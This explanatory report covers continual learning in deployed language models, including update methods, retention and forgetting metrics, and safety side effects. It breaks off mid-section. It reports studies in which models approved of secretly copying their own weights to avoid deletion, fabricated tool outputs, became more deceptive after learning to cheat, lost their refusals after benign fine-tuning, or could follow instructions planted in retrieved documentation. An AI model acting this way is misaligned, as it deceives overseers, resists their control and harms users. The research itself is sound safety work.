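# Continual learning in deployed language models: what is retained, what regresses, and who decides which changes last

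## How language models are updated after release

A large language model produces text a fragment at a time, using billions of numbers called weights that its developer sets during training. The weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so the model's knowledge goes out of date after training ends. In continual learning, a system instead learns through lasting updates while it is in use and keeps its earlier abilities. Researchers have pursued this for decades, mostly in networks far smaller than commercial models. The main obstacle is that training a network on something new tends to damage its existing abilities.

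### One assistant, one new library

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that a company trains in January. In March, some programmers release a new library, a package of ready-made code that other programs can call, which the assistant was not trained on. There are several ways to get the library into the assistant's answers, and they differ in what they change.

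A neural network consists of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start as random values. During training, the network predicts how a text continues, and a procedure compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes learning as essentially this changing of weights. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The assistant's January checkpoint contains nothing about the March library, though the assistant may still confidently write calls to functions that the library does not have.

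The company could train the model further. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here perhaps a few thousand correct programs that use the library. Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked answers, because the assistant writes its own programs, an automatic test runs them, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that passed. Companies also use large blocks of reinforcement learning before release, with scores that come from people's judgements, to settle how a model behaves and what it refuses. Either method can change the model's own weights. An adapter leaves those weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, which an operator can later remove. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for small changes, but turning a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual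 would take an absurd number of notes.

A deployed model can also use new information without further training. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, and a programmer can paste a new software library's documentation into it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in roughly two million tokens (word fragments), or about 25 novels. Retrieval software automates the pasting by searching an outside store of documents and inserting the relevant passages. A memory file is a note that the assistant or its user writes in one session and that the software loads at the start of the next. Coding agents keep such notes in files with names like CLAUDE.md. With any of these methods, an assistant whose weights date from January can correctly call a library released in March, because the instructions are in its context window.

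Training a model on new facts and having it look them up have different strengths. In November 2026 Inc. Russia, a business outlet, reported on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology for adding new facts to an existing model through further training. The researchers invented a world of plausible events between 2030 and 2035, with 41 scenarios and more than 24,000 entities, so that no model could already have been trained on the answers. They used a second language model to turn the events into training material consisting of mock news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers. Google's open model Gemma 3 reached 79.07% accuracy with Synapse, against 53.73% with a competing method, and the advantage was clearest on questions that required linking several events. But the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and plain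 lookup did better there. For the coding assistant, this would suggest looking up exact names and default values, and training for a sense of how the library's parts work together, though the parallel is loose because the test covered elections and storms, not code.

### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual life of a model as four sequential steps: the company trains the model, the company freezes its weights, testers evaluate it, and the company deploys it. Users then work with it for months while the company collects feedback and trains and tests a second version, which then replaces the first. Because the weights stay frozen, users get the same model the testers examined, and a safety evaluation can stay valid until the next version. A programmer who corrects the assistant's use of a software library a hundred times does not change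 the weights. Those corrections may or may not end up in the training data for the next version.

A frozen model can still give different answers to the same question, because models choose each piece of text partly at random. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a frozen system in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They write z_{s,t} for a system's internal state after turn t of session s, which can include weights, memories and earlier exchanges. The answer to an input x is a random draw from a distribution p(· | z_{s,t}, x). A system is frozen if z_{s,t} = z_{0,0} at every turn of every session, so the distribution depends only on x, not on who asks or when.

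By that standard, a chatbot with a memory feature is not frozen. If an assistant saves a note on Monday, its answers on Tuesday come from a different distribution, even though its weights are the same. When the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls deployed models frozen, it means only the weights. Both usages are reasonable, but a product with frozen weights may still behave differently than it did last week.

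After freezing a model's weights, providers still replace it with new versions, lately at short intervals. In October 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #192* that Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, although users could not yet try Carbon. By 26 November, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, which thezvi covered in *AI #196*.

Customers may not notice when a model is replaced, because the name their software uses can stay the same. xAI's documentation page *Grok 4.20* lists a model whose full name is stamped 0309, along with several aliases that point to it, including "grok-4.20" and "grok-4.20-reasoning-latest". A developer who uses an alias gets whatever version xAI currently attaches to it. Even a stamped name is a weak guarantee of the version, since one alias stamped 0304 also points to the 0309 model.

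The work needed to produce a new version varies, and a provider can release one without training a model from scratch. Synapse, for example, started from existing models and trained them further. A Transformer article overstates the requirement when it says developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. It also describes how researchers mix old material into new training to limit forgetting.

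### What counts as continual learning

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, informally defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. An agent here is a language model that software has equipped to carry out tasks. Whether an agent is a continual learner is close to a yes-or-no question, but how effective it is comes in degrees. Effectiveness depends on how constantly the updates happen, how efficiently the agent gains useful knowledge and abilities from them, and whether it avoids catastrophically forgetting what it could do before. The updates can be made to the context window, a memory bank, the tools, or the scaffold (the program that calls the model and organises its work), without changing the weights. On this view, a CLAUDE.md file with a line about the March library is an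 early form of continual learning.

Other definitions are narrower. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative counts only changes to the weights as continual learning, and treats a chatbot's recall of a user's name as mere lookup. The reason is partly practical. An operator can delete a bad document from a retrieval store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad pattern from the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that learning can happen in context, external stores or weights, but they exclude new version releases and one-off fine-tuning by users, because in neither case does the system adapt continuously and by itself to its experience. Under their definition, if the company fine-tunes the assistant on the library in April and ships the result as version 2, that is an update by the company rather than continual learning, even though the weights have changed permanently.

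The broad definition is useful because it includes changes in behaviour that involve no training, but it also groups very different things together. It even includes learning inside a single very long context, though as a weaker form than a weight update that persists indefinitely. This report uses the narrower term "write" for any change to a deployed system that outlasts the session in which it was made, whether the change is to weights, memory, instructions or tools. Saving a note about some documentation is a write, and so is fine-tuning, but pasting the documentation into a chat is not.

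"Forgetting" can also mean two different things, reverting and overwriting. An assistant reverts when a session ends and the pasted documentation disappears. It loses what it learned from the documentation but is otherwise unchanged. Overwriting happens when new training damages an ability the model already had, as when fine-tuning on the March library makes the assistant worse with an older library that half its users still depend on. Storing the lesson somewhere durable prevents reverting, but storing it in the weights risks overwriting, because a network spreads its knowledge across the same numbers that the new training adjusts. Researchers call a large loss from overwriting catastrophic forgetting, and first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

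Anyone who wants the assistant to learn the library permanently therefore has to train it while trying to preserve its older abilities, then find out which ones got worse anyway. Finding out is hard because nobody has a complete list of what the assistant could do in January. Somebody also has to decide whether to keep the change. The provider that trained the model, the deployer that built a product on it and the programmer who uses that product may disagree, because an update that helps everyone who has moved to the new library can make the assistant worse for a firm that has not.

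### Practice at the frontier laboratories in late 2026

As of 26 November 2026, there is no good public evidence that any general-purpose frontier model, meaning one of the most capable broad-use models of its day, updates its weights continuously from use. Some researchers had expected this to happen in 2026. In January, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify weight changes after deployment as a research topic and memory features as already widely used.

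Google researchers Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) write in *Language Models Need Sleep* that existing models cannot effectively transfer what they learn in context to their long-term parameters. They propose a scheduled offline phase in which the model stops taking input, moves recent information from short-term components into long-term weights, and then rehearses on material it has generated. Training would still be separate from serving, but it would happen on a repeating schedule instead of at the next release.

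Google publicised the method on 27 October. The experiments used open Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, not Gemini, and the new facts came from documents rather than conversations with users. Google did not report the computing cost of a sleep cycle and said nothing about deployment. Some readers took the method for a model that makes itself smarter, and Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* corrects that reading. Google's earlier Titans design, which Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025) introduced to a general audience in *Titans + MIRAS*, goes further in one respect because it updates a memory component while the model is running. Titans is also a research architecture.

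Grok is the nearest thing to a counterexample. *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (BASENOR, 2026), a post on a vendor's blog, relayed Elon Musk's statement in March that Grok 4.20 was getting weekly upgrades, and credited them to a "Rapid Learning Architecture". This evidence is thin because it rests on the word of the company's own head, and weekly upgrades could equally come from a faster version of the ordinary cycle of collecting feedback, training and releasing. The stamped model name in xAI's documentation fits that explanation better than it fits weights that change with every conversation.

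University researchers made another claim in November. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, with training tools switched off. Eight reported sessions under the main protocol produced three submitted edits and five withdrawals. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as they would need to in continual learning. The researchers ask that a person approve every model made this way.

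This section describes only what is on the public record. Providers disclose little about how often they change the weights behind a product, and a laboratory could be making unannounced updates, or testing continuous ones internally, without outsiders being able to tell.

Some companies with narrower products do retrain their models frequently on real use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has updated its own coding model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. According to Inc. Russia, the startup Trajectory sells a similar service. A firm chooses an open model and connects Trajectory's platform to its working applications, and the platform collects data on how well the model performs and retrains it automatically. The legal-software company Harvey uses the service to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. Trajectory's founders acknowledge that this resembles a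 system that improves itself, but say the difference is that people keep control of the training.

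## Which lasting changes alter what a model does

A write is a change that outlasts the session in which it was made. A firm makes one each time it retrains its coding model, which may be every few hours, and a user makes one when she asks a chatbot to remember her job title. The job title gives the chatbot one more fact to look up, but retraining can change how the model answers questions unrelated to the new material. A write is behaviour-changing if it alters what a system tends to do, beyond the facts it can look up. Operators would like to recognise such writes in advance, from where they are stored or what they contain.

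### Where a write can land

The same technique may or may not make a lasting change, depending on how a company uses it. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) sort 48 ways of adapting a trained model along six dimensions, including persistence. They note that prompting and retrieval both put text into the context window, and that the text may serve a single request or belong to a product's standing configuration. Only text in the standing configuration counts as a lasting change. *Continuous learning requires durability, not weight updates*, a note on the website Commonplace, likewise separates what disappears with the session from what stays.

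The stored key-value cache is a less familiar place to save a lasting change. As a model reads, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them when it produces later text. Software can save these numbers and load them in another session, so the model doesn't have to read the text again. In a 2025 design called Cartridges, Eyuboglu and colleagues train a compact set of keys and values on a whole collection of documents, then load that set ahead of the user's question.

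| Where the write lands | Whom it reaches | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every user of that version, on every task | Until the provider trains or replaces the model | No | Restore an earlier checkpoint, which also discards all later training |
| Adapter | Every request that the operator runs through it | Until the operator removes it | No | Unload it, unless someone has merged it into the weights |
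| Stored key-value cache | Every session that loads it | Until the operator deletes it or changes the model | No, though its source documents may survive | Delete it |
| Memory record | Usually one user or one project | Until someone edits or deletes it | Yes | Delete it, then look for later notes that relied on it |
| Instruction or skill file | Every session that loads it | Until someone edits it | Yes | Return to the previous version of the file |
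| Tool or surrounding code | Every session that uses it | Until someone changes the code | Yes, for a programmer | Return to the previous version of the code |

These cases are typical, but products vary. If a company shares one memory store among all its staff, for example, a single bad record reaches everyone. Undoing a write also doesn't reverse what the system did in the meantime. If an assistant followed a mistaken note for a week, deleting the note doesn't fix the code it wrote that week.

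### The claim that behaviour is the hard part

*Continual learning's open problem is behaviour, not knowledge*, a 2026 note on the same website, starts from a definition by Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, who described learning as any durable change in a system's capacity to adapt to its environment. The note divides such changes by the role of the new content, which can either serve as knowledge that a fixed policy looks up or be part of the policy itself and determine what the system does.

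On this account, ordinary data engineering has already solved the knowledge half of continual learning. Databases and retrieval stores hold far more than weights can, and adding an entry gives the system access to more information without changing how it tends to behave. Changing behaviour is the open problem, and there are two ways to do it. One is to update the weights, which needs heavy infrastructure, takes days to weeks per cycle, and can damage unrelated behaviour. The other is to edit text or code that the system reads as policy, such as prompts, notes, tools and tests. A programmer can save such an edit, compare it with the previous version and reverse it. According to the note, researchers treat these files as incidental infrastructure, although editing them is a method of learning that takes few resources.

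The note is an argument and reports no experiments. "Solved" is too strong for the knowledge half, because a model with ten relevant records in its context window can still fail to connect them. The note's practical advice is still sound for anything a person can state in a few sentences, but its assumption that one can tell the two roles apart when making the write is doubtful.

### Hard cases for the distinction

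Suppose the documentation for the March library contains the sentence "Always turn off certificate checks when connecting." The company adds the documentation to its retrieval store, which appears to just add knowledge. But the assistant receives the retrieved page and the programmer's request as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates information from instructions. If the assistant then turns off certificate checks in everybody's code, the company has made a behaviour-changing write by accident, and an attacker could do the same on purpose. The Commonplace note can accommodate this case because it sorts content by how the model uses it, but this means the company can no longer sort its writes by folder.

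User profiles, which the note counts as knowledge, are harder to classify. A memory record might describe a user as a novelist who was once discouraged by an editor's criticism. Both details are facts, but a model that already tends to please people may praise the novelist's next chapter more because of them. This affects the novelist even though the weights are the same and one could argue that the model, which always adapted to its audience, has only learned who the audience is. One way to test for the effect is to submit the same chapter with and without the record and compare the faults the model points out. If it points out fewer with the record, the record changed its behaviour.

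A skill file, a set of written instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the file's description, fits the note's argument best. A programmer can add a line telling the agent to run all the tests before it reports that a fix works, and delete the line if she dislikes the result. But she cannot tell from reading the line how the agent will behave. The agent might ignore it late in a long session, or needlessly run tests for twenty minutes after correcting a typo. The next version of the model may also respond differently to the same words. Skill files are easy to write and undo, but somebody still has to test them.

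### A fact trained into the weights

The last hard case is a plain fact trained into a model's weights. The fact is knowledge, but the weights that store it also store behaviour. *Learning New Facts Can Change LLM Behaviour* (Juggins, 2026) tested this case with the invented fact that in 2027 a prestigious research consortium concludes that certain advanced language models count as moral persons. Juggins generated 6,903 documents written as if this were true, ranging from trade journalism to patent claims, and trained the open model Qwen3-32B on them three times over.

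The trained model mostly gave answers consistent with the fact, even when a second model argued against it. Juggins then asked 50 questions about an AI that had taken money from its user's bitcoin wallet as pay for degrading work. The share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38%. It was even higher when he left the weights unchanged and instead pasted a summary of the fact into the context window.

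He then used Petri, a tool in which one model questions another over many turns and a third scores the transcript. In an interview about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person. In one run it approved of secretly copying its own weights to another server to avoid deletion. The invented report covered eleven specific systems from 2027, none of them Qwen3-32B. In five workplace scenarios that also set human interests against AI interests, the trained model behaved much like the original. The results of a sixth are hard to interpret because the trained model had started making up tool outputs.

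The experiment tested only one fact, with at most five runs per scenario. The scoring model also marked the trained model down for citing a consortium that does not exist, which its training had guaranteed it would do. Juggins did not have the time or money to run the interviews on the version that had the fact in its context window. Still, the experiment shows that a lasting change containing no instructions can alter a model's behavior a great deal on one topic and hardly at all elsewhere. Juggins suspects that the model needs a cue, such as the year 2027, before the new fact has any effect.

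Text in the context window can have a larger immediate effect than training, as in the bitcoin questions, but a trained-in fact is harder to argue away. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that models with a false fact only in the prompt gave it up when challenged, while models trained on synthetic documents kept asserting it. One trained model still asserted that cakes bake at 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

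Models also inappropriately apply facts they learn in training to unrelated contexts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this priming and studies it with 1,320 varied texts built for the purpose. The paper predicts the size of the effect from the probability the model assigned to a text's keyword before learning the text.

### Emergent misalignment

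Training on bad examples can have much broader effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and published a further account in 2026.

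Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI to check whether the result was specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they prepared three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

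Training on wrong answers from any of the fields tested produced misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch by skimming the data. Misalignment also appeared without worked examples when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each attempt, yet it became misaligned well outside the field of training.

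Later work has reproduced the effect in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates between 16.67% and 35% across the models and fields it covers, and rarely any after matched training on good answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites work that produced the effect in models with only half a billion weights, using the smallest possible kind of LoRA adapter in a few layers.

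These percentages don't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because Betley and colleagues chose the 44 questions to include ones that might draw out bad answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

The training data in these studies was mostly wrong by design, but real training data is usually mixed. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the model became mildly misaligned once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code, 75% of the examples had to be insecure. Training on ordinary human-written data made a model broadly misaligned only if the training also made it slightly incoherent or the original model already had a slight problem. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks scored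 0% on the 44 questions, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o after training on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. From its 2.1 million components, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the training, then artificially raised and lowered these to see how the model's answers changed. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the researchers called it the toxic persona. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it made the misaligned models behave better.

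In their explanation, a model first learns to imitate many sorts of people, including unpleasant ones, by training on a great deal of text. If someone later trains it to give bad medical advice, becoming more like a character who would give such advice lowers its training error. The model then also acquires that character's other habits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that the training draws on a persona already present in the model. It cites a 2025 finding by Soligo and colleagues that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same pattern of internal activity.

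A rival explanation, that the model forgets its safety training, cannot explain all of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated the bad-advice training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It had no trained refusals to forget, yet it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Kaczér and colleagues mention one finding that supports the forgetting explanation, which is that harmless data can also cause some misalignment, though far less than malicious data.

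The persona account does not by itself explain why a model takes on a whole character instead of learning only the narrow habit. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Soligo and colleagues, which found that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. If that is right, training tends towards the broad change because it is easier.

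### Refusals eroded by harmless examples

Forgetting better explains a less dramatic side effect, which matters more in practice because it can occur without bad data. Providers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training on ordinary material can undo this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two open models with seven to eight billion weights on random samples from Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then measured what share of a standard set of harmful requests each model answered. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follow, with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

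| Training on Alpaca | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6 |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0 |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0 |
| LoRA adapter, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2 |
| LoRA adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3 |

The main result is the jump to 75.4% after training on 100 harmless examples. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent it. A version first trained on 256 refusals rose from 0% to 85.7%, and one first trained on about 10,000 reached 59.6%. However, the training was aggressive. The model went through the 100 examples five times, with all its weights being updated, and lost almost 14 points of general knowledge. A company that ran any standard test would probably notice. After 5,000 examples, the model was close to guessing on MMLU, where random answers score about 25%.

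The adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying. The share of harmful requests it answered rose roughly sevenfold, while its general knowledge fell by only about three points. Many companies would accept that drop for a model that suits their task, and a test of general ability would have given almost no warning that the model was answering more harmful requests.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists explanations that include safety training that affects only the first few words of an answer, and training data that resembles the safety data too closely. One popular explanation is that a minority of examples have gradients that push the model's weights in directions that conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 examples with the least conflict. In the model without extra safety training,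 this reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 76.2% with random examples to 52.7%, still more than half. A second selection method reduced it to 66.7%.

Their own explanation is that the model still recognises a harmful request and loses the link from recognising it to refusing. They support this with a measure of how sensitive refusals are to the weights. For a block of weights *b*, they compute the gradient *g* of the log-probability of a refusal for each of *N* harmful requests, and average the products:

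*F_b* = (1/*N*) Σ *g gᵀ*

The largest eigenvalue of *F_b* measures how strongly refusals respond when the weights move in the most sensitive direction. After training on 100 harmless examples, it grew 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, while the corresponding eigenvalue for science questions grew 1.2-fold. This does not establish the direction of causation, because the gradient of a response's log-probability also tends to grow when the response becomes less likely.

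The recovery experiments are more persuasive. When Guo and colleagues made the version that had been trained on 10,000 refusals begin its answers with an apology, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 59.6% to 2.1% without any further training. Ten safety examples lowered it to 0%. Ten examples can't teach a model what counts as harmful, so it must have retained that knowledge. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in models that take speech as input. Training suppressed their refusals but left their ability to detect harm intact.

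It remains unclear how common the erosion is. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council trained four small models with LoRA on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). On the four datasets with checkable answers, harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then less common. By the end, both models with eight billion weights were about as safe as at the start, one smaller model was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead reports that refusals weakened steadily as training continued, though more mildly for maths and code than for harmful data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial erosion after LoRA training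 on grade-school maths, one of the datasets in the Canadian study.

Measurement may account for part of the disagreement. Some models in the Canadian study had been trained on multiple-choice questions and answered everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information. The automatic judge labeled many of these letters unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that conclusions changed with the choice of test questions and judge. The same problem could inflate the 71.2% in the table above, since a model that has lost most of its general knowledge may also produce nonsense that a judge mislabels. This is less likely to explain the adapter result, where general knowledge was nearly intact. So the erosion appears to be real, but a percentage measured with one model and training recipe should not be applied to another. All these results come from models far smaller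 than commercial ones.

### How far the side effects can be reduced

A harmful change can often be repaired with little further training when someone knows what went wrong. Wang and colleagues further trained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misalignment to 0.1%, representing one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, although that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original level.

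An operator can also adjust the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, this only partly corrected the misalignment. Steering the Llama model towards honesty lowered its misaligned rate from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Its original rate was zero.

Prevention would be better, since repair depends on noticing the fault. Kaczér and colleagues compared five defences that a provider could apply while a customer trains a model. One adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

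*L* = *L*_CE + λ *D*_KL(θ, θ₀)

*L*_CE is the ordinary training error, and *D*_KL measures how far the predictions of the new weights θ differ from those of the original weights θ₀. λ sets how much that difference counts. The penalty prevented emergent misalignment, but it applies to wanted changes as well as bad ones, and the model did poorly at learning an arithmetic task with unfamiliar rules.

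Two other defences push the model towards evil during training, one by altering its internal activity and the other by telling it in the prompt that it is evil. The push is meant to leave the model with less to learn from the bad data, and it is absent when people use the model. Both defences were fairly effective when the model was trained on worked examples. Under reinforcement learning, adding an evil trait could stop the model from learning its task at all.

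Mixing in good examples chosen by a formula gave the best overall result. Kaczér and colleagues measured how well several deliberately misaligned models and the original aligned model predicted each candidate answer. They chose the answers that the misaligned models predicted worst relative to the aligned model. They also had to remove refusals, which otherwise made the trained model's answers to general questions less coherent. Randomly chosen good examples did less to prevent misalignment and also made the model less coherent. The researchers consider none of the methods perfect.

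Defences often weaken with longer training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a penalty on misaligned components that stopped working by the second pass through the data, because the model learned the same behaviour another way. The paper's proposed method, which removes the relevant directions outright, still worked at that stage. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* found that four existing defences considerably delayed the loss of refusals but did not stop it. In the table above, LoRA also protected refusals much less at 5,000 examples than at 100. *RefusalGuard* preserves refusals much better than plain LoRA, but in a test with harmful training data it was less accurate on school maths, scoring 63.5% against LoRA's 72.5%.

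### Why reading the training data is not enough

A careful reviewer would have correctly approved each of the Alpaca examples. A reviewer without medical training would miss subtly wrong health advice. Kaczér and colleagues cite a case in which training on unpopular aesthetic preferences was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

Even better reviewers could not predict a model's behaviour from the training examples alone, because the same data affects different models differently. After LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama answered 44.8% of harmful requests and Qwen answered 9.1%. With 100 examples, Llama's figure was 75.4% or 2.4%, depending on whether training could change all the weights. The amount of computation is also a poor guide, since Afdideh and colleagues point to editing techniques that change behaviour substantially with negligible computation.

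Some measurements give advance warning of changes in behavior. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow training to partly predict how it would answer them afterward. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona become more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. Google DeepMind predicted priming from the model's own probabilities. These are still tests, because they all require running the model, but they could help a provider decide early which updates to examine most closely.

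A provider that changes a model's weights therefore has to test the model's behaviour, including on subjects outside the training. Questions about code would not have revealed the bank robbery. The tests also need to include cues from the new material, because Juggins's model seemed ordinary until a conversation turned to the moral status of AI. One general test for malice is not enough, because the model that had learned to cheat got a perfect score on such a test.

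## Retention: what an update can destroy, and how the loss is measured

Fine-tuning the coding assistant on the March library can overwrite its ability to use an older library, because training adjusts the weights both skills depend on only to improve predictions on the new examples. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference.

Retention is how much of a model's earlier abilities and dispositions survives an update. Testers usually measure it by comparing the model's scores before and after the update. If a score drops, the model may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it when asked in the usual way.

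### Why learning one task harms another

Call the old task A and the new one B. A model's loss on A, written *L*_A, is a number that rises as its predictions on A get worse. Training on B moves the weights from θ to θ + Δ. If the move is small, the new loss on A is approximately

*L*_A(θ + Δ) ≈ *L*_A(θ) + *g*ᵀΔ + ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ

Here *g* is the gradient, or the slope of A's loss with respect to each weight, and *H* is the curvature, or how fast those slopes change as the weights move. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) use this approximation in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* to explain why some models forget more than others. The trained model is near a minimum of A's loss, where the slope is almost zero, so the gradient term is small. Most of the damage then comes from the curvature term, which depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the loss curves upward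 in that direction.

The damage an update does to A depends on its direction. Suppose a model has only two weights, and A's curvature is 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss on A by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while moving the second by 0.1 raises it by only 0.005. Moving the first weight by 0.2 raises the loss by 2, because the increase grows with the square of the distance. Training on B uses no information about A's curvature, so it may well move the first weight.

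*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh et al., 2020) had already explained forgetting with this approximation, but it left out the slope term by assuming that training on A was complete, which is not always true. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) measured both terms in small image classifiers early in their training on B. The slope accounted for 10% to 35% of the estimated damage when a network had learned A well, and up to 57% when it had reached only 78% accuracy on A. The slope may also matter in language models, which have many half-learned abilities, but Kwapong did not test a language model.

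The slope term can also be negative, in which case learning B improves A. Training on the March library might make the assistant better with an older library that follows the same conventions.

Watts and colleagues tested the curvature explanation by pretraining small language models with a procedure that favours flat regions of the loss landscape. They then trained these models and ordinary ones on code until both had learned it equally well. In the models with 60 million weights, the loss on the original text rose by 0.1 with the procedure and by 0.5 without it. In a model with a billion weights, using the procedure only in the last phase of pretraining reduced forgetting by 31% after later training on maths. Before the new training, the flatter small models scored about the same as the ordinary ones or slightly worse, so testing the base models would not have shown that the flatter ones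 would forget less.

The approximation holds only near the starting weights. In Kwapong's experiments, forgetting was fast when the tasks shared outputs. The weights soon moved so far that a description of task A's loss landscape saved before training on task B was no longer accurate.

### The matrix of scores

To measure forgetting over a series of updates, researchers test the model on every task after every stage of training. They write R(*i*, *j*) for the score on task *j* after stage *i*, with row 0 for the model before the first stage. The following scores are invented.

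| When the test takes place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| After learning task 1 | 70 | 34 | 36 |
| After learning task 2 | 61 | 65 | 41 |
| After learning task 3 | 55 | 62 | 60 |

Just after learning each task, the model scores 70, 65 and 60. At the end it scores 55, 62 and 60. Backward transfer is the average change between those two moments, over every task except the last, which has had no time to suffer. David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed the measure in 2017, and Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, write it for *K* tasks as

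BWT = (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ [R(*K*, *k*) − R(*k*, *k*)], for *k* = 1 to *K* − 1

In the example, this is ((55 − 70) + (62 − 65)) / 2 = −9 points. A negative value means that later training lowered the average score on earlier tasks.

Forward transfer measures whether earlier training helps with tasks that the model has not yet trained on:

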